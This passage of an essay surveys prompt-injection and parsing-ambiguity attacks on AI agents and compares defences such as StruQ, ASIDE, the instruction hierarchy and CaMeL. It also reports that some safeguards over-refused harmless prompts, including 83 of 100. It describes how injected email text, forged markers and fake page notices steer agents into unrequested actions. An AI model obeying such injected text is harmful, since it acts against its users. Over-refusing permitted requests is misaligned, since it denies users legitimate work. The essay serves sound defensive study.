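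### Demonstrations on real products

Reports about products often give no success rate. NeuralTrust's test of Atlas showed that a malformed link could direct the agent, but did not measure how often it did. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and consider it valuable, since one example can reveal a flaw that nobody had looked for. Readers misinterpret the example when they treat it as typical or use it to compare products.

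How much one demonstration reveals depends on which component failed. Conventional software usually handles the same input the same way. If a browser sends a malformed link to its assistant once, it will probably do so again until someone changes the code. A language model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. Zhan and colleagues repeated an identical run with settings meant to remove randomness, and between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes still changed. The browser's part of the Atlas failure was therefore probably more repeatable than ChatGPT's.

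Vulnerability counts are also easy to misread as rates. Deng and colleagues tested 942 commercial agents and reported 70 distinct vulnerabilities. Dividing 70 by 942 gives about 7%, but the share of agents that were vulnerable may be different, because one agent could have several vulnerabilities. The 7% also isn't the chance that an attack on a given agent would work.

### What an evaluation should report

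An evaluation of the shop's assistant should record where in the system each attempt stopped. *Breaking the Code* (2025), which tests AI coding agents, is a useful example. It reports four rates, each as a share of all prompts: how often the agent complied, how often it also produced harmful code, how often that code also had no syntax errors, and how often it also ran. Using the same method, the tester would report that 40% of attempts passed the guard, 20% also reached a model that understood them, and 6% also produced the code. Because all three rates have the same denominator, a reader can see where attempts failed.

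Understanding is the hardest of these steps to measure, because a model that refuses may or may not have understood the request. The tester could break up the words of harmless questions the same way, such as ones about the shop's opening hours, and count the correct answers. This is only an estimate, because the requests for codes use different words. The tester should also run the attacks with the guard switched off and on the complete system, because results for separate layers may not predict how the layers work together.

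Zhan and colleagues ask researchers who study forged templates to report the token numbers that the model received as well as the text. *AdversariaLLM* saves the full sequence, including the system message and the template. This can reveal changes that don't appear in the attacker's text, such as the current date inserted by a template. A tester who uses a hosted service should state that the tokens are unknown.

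The tester also needs to know what the system does without the attack. For an instruction hidden in an email, the best control is the same request from the user, as in the ratios that Edelman and colleagues calculated. For broken-up words, it is the same request in plain words. If the shop's assistant gives out the code to 6% of customers who simply ask for it, breaking up the words has achieved nothing. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain prompts and 18.65% of the same prompts after a jailbreak, so the rate without a jailbreak was already more than half the rate with one.

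Results should also show how a system handles harmless inputs, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together held the attack success rate to about 2%, but they also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Testing the safeguards separately would have predicted 60 refusals. The full system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in another set, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly. Tests of parser repairs should include harmless text that the repair might damage, such as flag emoji or a programmer's question about message markers.

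Finally, the evaluation should give the product version, the date and the settings, including the number of tries per request and the method of judging success. Companies change classifiers and prompts without changing a product's name, so a rate measured in March may not apply in April. Zhan and colleagues name the version of vLLM they tested, so developers running a later version can check whether it still lets forged markers through.

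## Whether the ambiguity can be removed

A test can show that a repair closed one gap, but a developer would rather have a design in which no such gap can open. There is a short argument that such a design exists:

1. A parsing-ambiguity attack needs two components that read the same input differently.
2. A system can parse each input once, reject anything unclear, and give every component the same parsed result.
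3. Therefore, a system's designers can make these attacks impossible.

The premise about two readings is true by definition, but making the readings agree does not necessarily prevent the harm. With nameless tokenization, for instance, models correctly identified a forged system message as part of the user's text, yet on average they followed it more often than before. People can reasonably dispute the premise about parsing once, and whether it holds depends on what the system has to parse.

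### Where one reading is enough

The premise holds best for the lunch order with two guest numbers. If the approval program rejects any order with two guest lines and passes on its parsed record instead of the text, the ordering program has nothing to interpret. Only one parser remains, so nobody has to prove that two parsers agree, which may be impossible. The defence that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built for tool calls works in much the same way.

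The ambiguity can be removed if a written rule defines valid input, one program applies the rule, and every later program uses the result. The last condition is easy to break by accident. If a program turns the result back into text and another program parses that text, the two can again interpret it differently, as Zoom's server and its users' chat programs did.

Web addresses can meet all three conditions. A browser can open an address that passes the check and show an error for one that fails, whether or not it has separate modes for addresses and questions. Message markers can also meet them, because with nameless tokenization only the template can produce reserved tokens.

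Developers can also apply the design to a model's output. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe a common but weaker approach, in which an application requests data in a set format, tries to parse the answer and forces the result into the expected type. An invalid answer can then become a record with missing values, such as a lunch order without the number of guests. They favour strict type-checking and suggest that the declared type could also include conditions on the values, such as, for the office, a limit of 20 guests.

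When an answer fails the check, they want the parser to produce a clear error message that the application can send back to the model for another try. Quoting the rejected text in that message gives an attacker's words another way into the model's input, so it is safer to name only the field and the fault.

### Rejecting unclear input or cleaning it

A program that finds a fault in an input can refuse the input or change it. If it refuses the input, no later component can misread it. If it changes the input, it passes on a message that nobody wrote, and the sender, the user and the model may each have a different version. For example, a clean-up program working as intended produced the caterer's "14 18 people".

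Cleaning also destroys content, and how much is lost depends on the user's task. Yang and colleagues asked models to make exact copies of text containing message markers. The models never succeeded after any filter, but they succeeded 74.0% of the time with nameless tokenization. When asked to replace each marker with "REDACTED", they succeeded 50.0% of the time after a filter that swapped each marker for a placeholder, slightly more than the 41.6% with nameless tokenization.

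Rejecting input usually discards more than the suspect text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences against prompt injection. Only six work on a passage or a single token. Another eight judge everything the model has received as a whole and stop the task if they find an injection, so if an email contained one hostile sentence, the manager would also lose the menu and the delivery time.

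An attacker who wants to disrupt the office could add a forbidden marker to the end of a long email thread, and the assistant would refuse the whole thread. None of the 41 defences protects availability, the system's ability to keep working under attack.

Rejection therefore works well for input that somebody can correct and send again, such as a mistyped link, an order form or a tool call. It works poorly for an old email, because the manager can't ask the caterer to rewrite it. For message markers, keeping the characters but giving them no structural effect is better than either choice.

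### Why ordinary language is harder

That choice works because software alone decides what counts as a marker. No written grammar determines what is being requested in an English sentence, or of whom. "Please confirm 18 guests by noon" is information if the manager wants a summary of the email, but a task if she has told her assistant to do whatever the caterer needs. The words and their source are the same in both cases, so a parser that receives only the email can't label the sentence correctly. A system that rejected every sentence of this kind would reject a lot of business email.

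A language model also can't take in a parsed record directly, as an ordering program can. The application has to write the record out as tokens, and the model then has to work out the structure again, however carefully the application parsed it. The data injections that Choi and colleagues tested often succeeded even though the mail tool had escaped and labelled the text correctly, and the role probes of Ye and colleagues suggest that style can outweigh a correct label.

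Developers have responded by making the label harder for the model to miss, training the model to act on it, or building the system so that a misreading can do little damage. To compare these approaches, suppose a manager asks her AI assistant to put the delivery time from a caterer's email into her calendar. The email gives the time as 12:30, but someone who broke into the caterer's account has added a sentence asking the reader to cancel Thursday's room booking.

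### Separate channels for instructions and data

Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. *StruQ* (2024) applied this idea to language models as "structured queries". A program in front of the model takes the instruction and the data as two inputs, removes any reserved markers from the data, and joins the two with its own markers. The developers also train the model to answer only the instruction part. For the lunch email, the manager's request goes into one part and the whole email into the other.

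The program in front of the model can guarantee where the data begins and ends, but the model has only learned to ignore instructions inside the data. *StruQ* reports security against a wide range of handwritten attacks but only an improvement against attacks optimised by computer search. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the success of optimised attacks in the original tests was 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for a successor, SecAlign, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence that both models stayed useful came from one benchmark, AlpacaFarm, so the re-evaluation tested them on two others. It also tested both models against attacks designed specifically for them.

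A marker at the start of an email may be hundreds of tokens away from the hostile sentence. The word "cancel" has the same embedding there as in a request from the manager, so the model has to work out its role from the context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the label into every token instead. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and gives each pair a quarter turn:

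(x, y) → (−y, x).

If the embedding of "cancel" were (3, 1, 2, 5), it would stay that way in the manager's request and become (−1, 3, −5, 2) in the email. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers but are rotated the same way. The model doesn't have to learn the rotation itself, and distances between data tokens stay the same, so it can reuse much of what it has learned about words. Developers then train it on ordinary instructions and data, in this case 51,800 examples, none containing attacks. The attacker can't undo the rotation by writing different text, because the application rotates the embeddings of everything from the mail tool.

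Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with versions of the same models that had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining the markers. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Test | Markers and a prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, cases like the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
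| StruQ, other cases | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the last test, the rate fell from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral 7B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. Still, there is good evidence that the rotation itself matters. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected sentence ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often.

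With ASIDE, the assistant is more likely to leave the room booking alone, but the method guarantees only which tokens the application rotates, not what the model does with them. It may also make the model less useful. Zverev and colleagues found little change in usefulness on general requests, but Yang and colleagues measured a clear loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. Developers who use a closed model through a paid service can't add the rotation.

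A more basic objection is that two labels are too few. ASIDE rotates both the sender's name and the body of an email because both are data, so a forged sender inside the body looks no different from a real one. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more levels of trust, but they haven't tested this. They tested only single exchanges in which the application knew each text's role in advance. The Atlas browser treated the pasted link as the user's request, so ASIDE would have embedded the attacker's words as an instruction.

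### Training models to rank their sources

A model with more than two levels of trust needs a rule for conflicts between them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024, the instruction hierarchy, which later became the ranking in the harmony format. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, from system down to tool. Then

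Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer asks for English and the manager asks for a summary of at most three lines, the model should write three lines or fewer in English. If the manager asks for French instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model should follow the developer's instruction.

In the lunch email example, the assistant can both add the delivery time to the calendar and cancel the room, so the two instructions don't conflict, and the rule, read literally, requires the model to follow both. Guo and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they call tool messages untrusted and count it as a failure when a model follows an injected instruction. But a ranking needs something more to stop an injection like this, such as a developer's instruction to change bookings only when the user asks. The model would then ignore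 the caterer's sentence because it conflicts with an instruction from a higher role.

Guo and colleagues train a model on the hierarchy with simple tasks, such as always including the word "kiwi", so that a failure reflects a mistake about priority and not a lack of ability. A second model acts as the attacker. It writes a message from a lower role, tries it on the model in training, and revises it after each failed attempt. A short program checks whether the answer follows the higher-priority rule. Some tasks penalise needless refusals, such as refusing to reveal a password that the developer has said isn't confidential.

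Training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. On a fixed set of prompt injections, its robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but human attackers still sometimes beat the trained model. With a bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of task type and system, 127 paid testers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, or 7.1% when it also checked its own answers. These tasks were of the same kinds as those in training, so the trained model may do worse on other kinds.

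The training left scores on science and mathematics about the same, but the share of chat answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the tasks that penalised refusals made the model slightly more robust, at 95.7%, but lowered its helpfulness score on safety-related requests from 0.773 to 0.613.

Other work suggests that models still follow the hierarchy inconsistently. On *Choose Sides*, a benchmark described in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), some of the eight models tested followed the hierarchy, some were unaffected by it, and some went against it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) finds that current models perform poorly when the conflict is between two whole tasks rather than two requirements, such as answering in English and answering in French. It also finds that existing training sets lack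 conflicts between whole tasks. An injected instruction is often a whole task, such as the request to cancel the room.

A model that perfectly follows the ranking of instruction sources will still obey untrusted text that it mistakes for a higher-ranked instruction, and training it to follow the ranking better would make it obey such text more reliably. Guo and colleagues included fake system messages in their tests, and the trained model resisted more of them. But in experiments by Edelman and colleagues, training against one misleading cue gave little protection against another.

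### Limiting what outside text can cause

A developer could instead assume that the model will sometimes misread its input. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from this assumption. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. For the lunch email, the plan might be:

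```
email = get_open_email()
time = extract(email, "delivery time")
add_to_calendar("Lunch delivery", time)
```

The planning model wrote this plan before the email was opened. Even if the quarantined model then treats the hostile sentence as an instruction, it can't cancel the room, because it can only return a value for "time" and no line of the plan cancels anything. This is a guarantee about behaviour, which neither ASIDE nor the hierarchy provides.

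*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control flow integrity" to mean that the plan fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. The plan doesn't fix the values those actions use, so an attacker who changes a time from 12:30 to 14:00 can still get the wrong time into the calendar. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. For example, a policy could allow a time from an email into the manager's own calendar, but not into an invitation to people who aren't allowed to read that email.

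Outside text can also determine which of the actions already in the plan the assistant takes. When the manager asks the assistant to move a team meeting if the delivery is late, the email determines whether the assistant moves it. Foerster and colleagues call the abuse of such choices branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, where untrusted data can likewise select a planned branch but can't add one.

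How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the setting. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. They work for a security company and were proposing their own additions to CaMeL, so their account isn't neutral. Choi and colleagues found a much larger reduction in CaMeL's strict mode, where the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence. The two results probably involve different models and policies.

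Foerster and colleagues tried a harder case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must plan in advance for every window or notice that might appear. Plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

They report that the design keeps "up to 57%" of the performance of leading models. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the protected version solved 62 of the 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, but with a single attempt it solved only 31, or 28%. The defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Fides, a related design that calls the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times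 as many.

Foerster and colleagues also showed that branch steering works in practice. Their agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to another website. The researchers added checks that compared the screen with the page's code or used a second model, but attacks still got through, and the stricter checks also blocked harmless tasks.

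Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If the manager says "follow the caterer's instructions for confirming the order", the steps are in the email, which the planning model must not read. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and count 34 of the 41 defences as unable to handle them. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL treats whatever the user submits as trusted, so it would have based its plan on the malformed link in Atlas as if the user had written it. A summary can also repeat a hostile sentence to the manager, who might then cancel the room herself.

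### The dispute over complete repair

People who think parsing ambiguity can be removed completely could point out that much of what gets past CaMeL doesn't depend on it. If an email from a caterer's account gives a false delivery time, every component reads the same false time, so a better parser wouldn't detect the problem.

A forged record inside an email exploits a misreading, which supporters would address by having the plan take the sender's name directly from the mail program with ordinary code, leaving only the body to the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller recommend conventional parsers for structured data because they are faster and cheaper than a second model. Such parsers would also keep the model from deciding where one record ends and the next begins. On this view, developers should keep moving decisions out of the model until it handles only values that can do little harm.

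The objection is that people use these assistants because they can act on free text. Only a reader of the body of a caterer's email can tell whether the caterer is asking for confirmation or has changed the order. If the answer affects what happens next, the model's reading helps control the system, and checking the form of its answer cannot show that it understood the email. A designer can forbid such tasks or accept some misreadings.

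Results so far are discouraging for requests whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such requests, though not CaMeL, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Progent, which restricts tool calls by rule, almost eliminated attacks that switched one tool for another, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks. Progent also did little against false information that led the agent to the wrong branch or the wrong sum. Another defence, Task Shield, took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. The tests all used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer models may do better.

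How much a complete repair would limit an assistant therefore depends on how many requests it can plan before it reads any outside text. Foerster and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because computer tasks were more predictable than they had expected and stronger planning models solved more of them. Wang and colleagues argue that common benchmarks contain too few context-dependent tasks, which makes defences that ignore outside text look better than they are. Both teams used benchmarks, and neither measured how often real users ask for each kind of task. "Put the delivery time in my calendar" is easy to plan in advance, but a busy manager may be more likely to type "deal with this email", which is harder to plan without reading the email.
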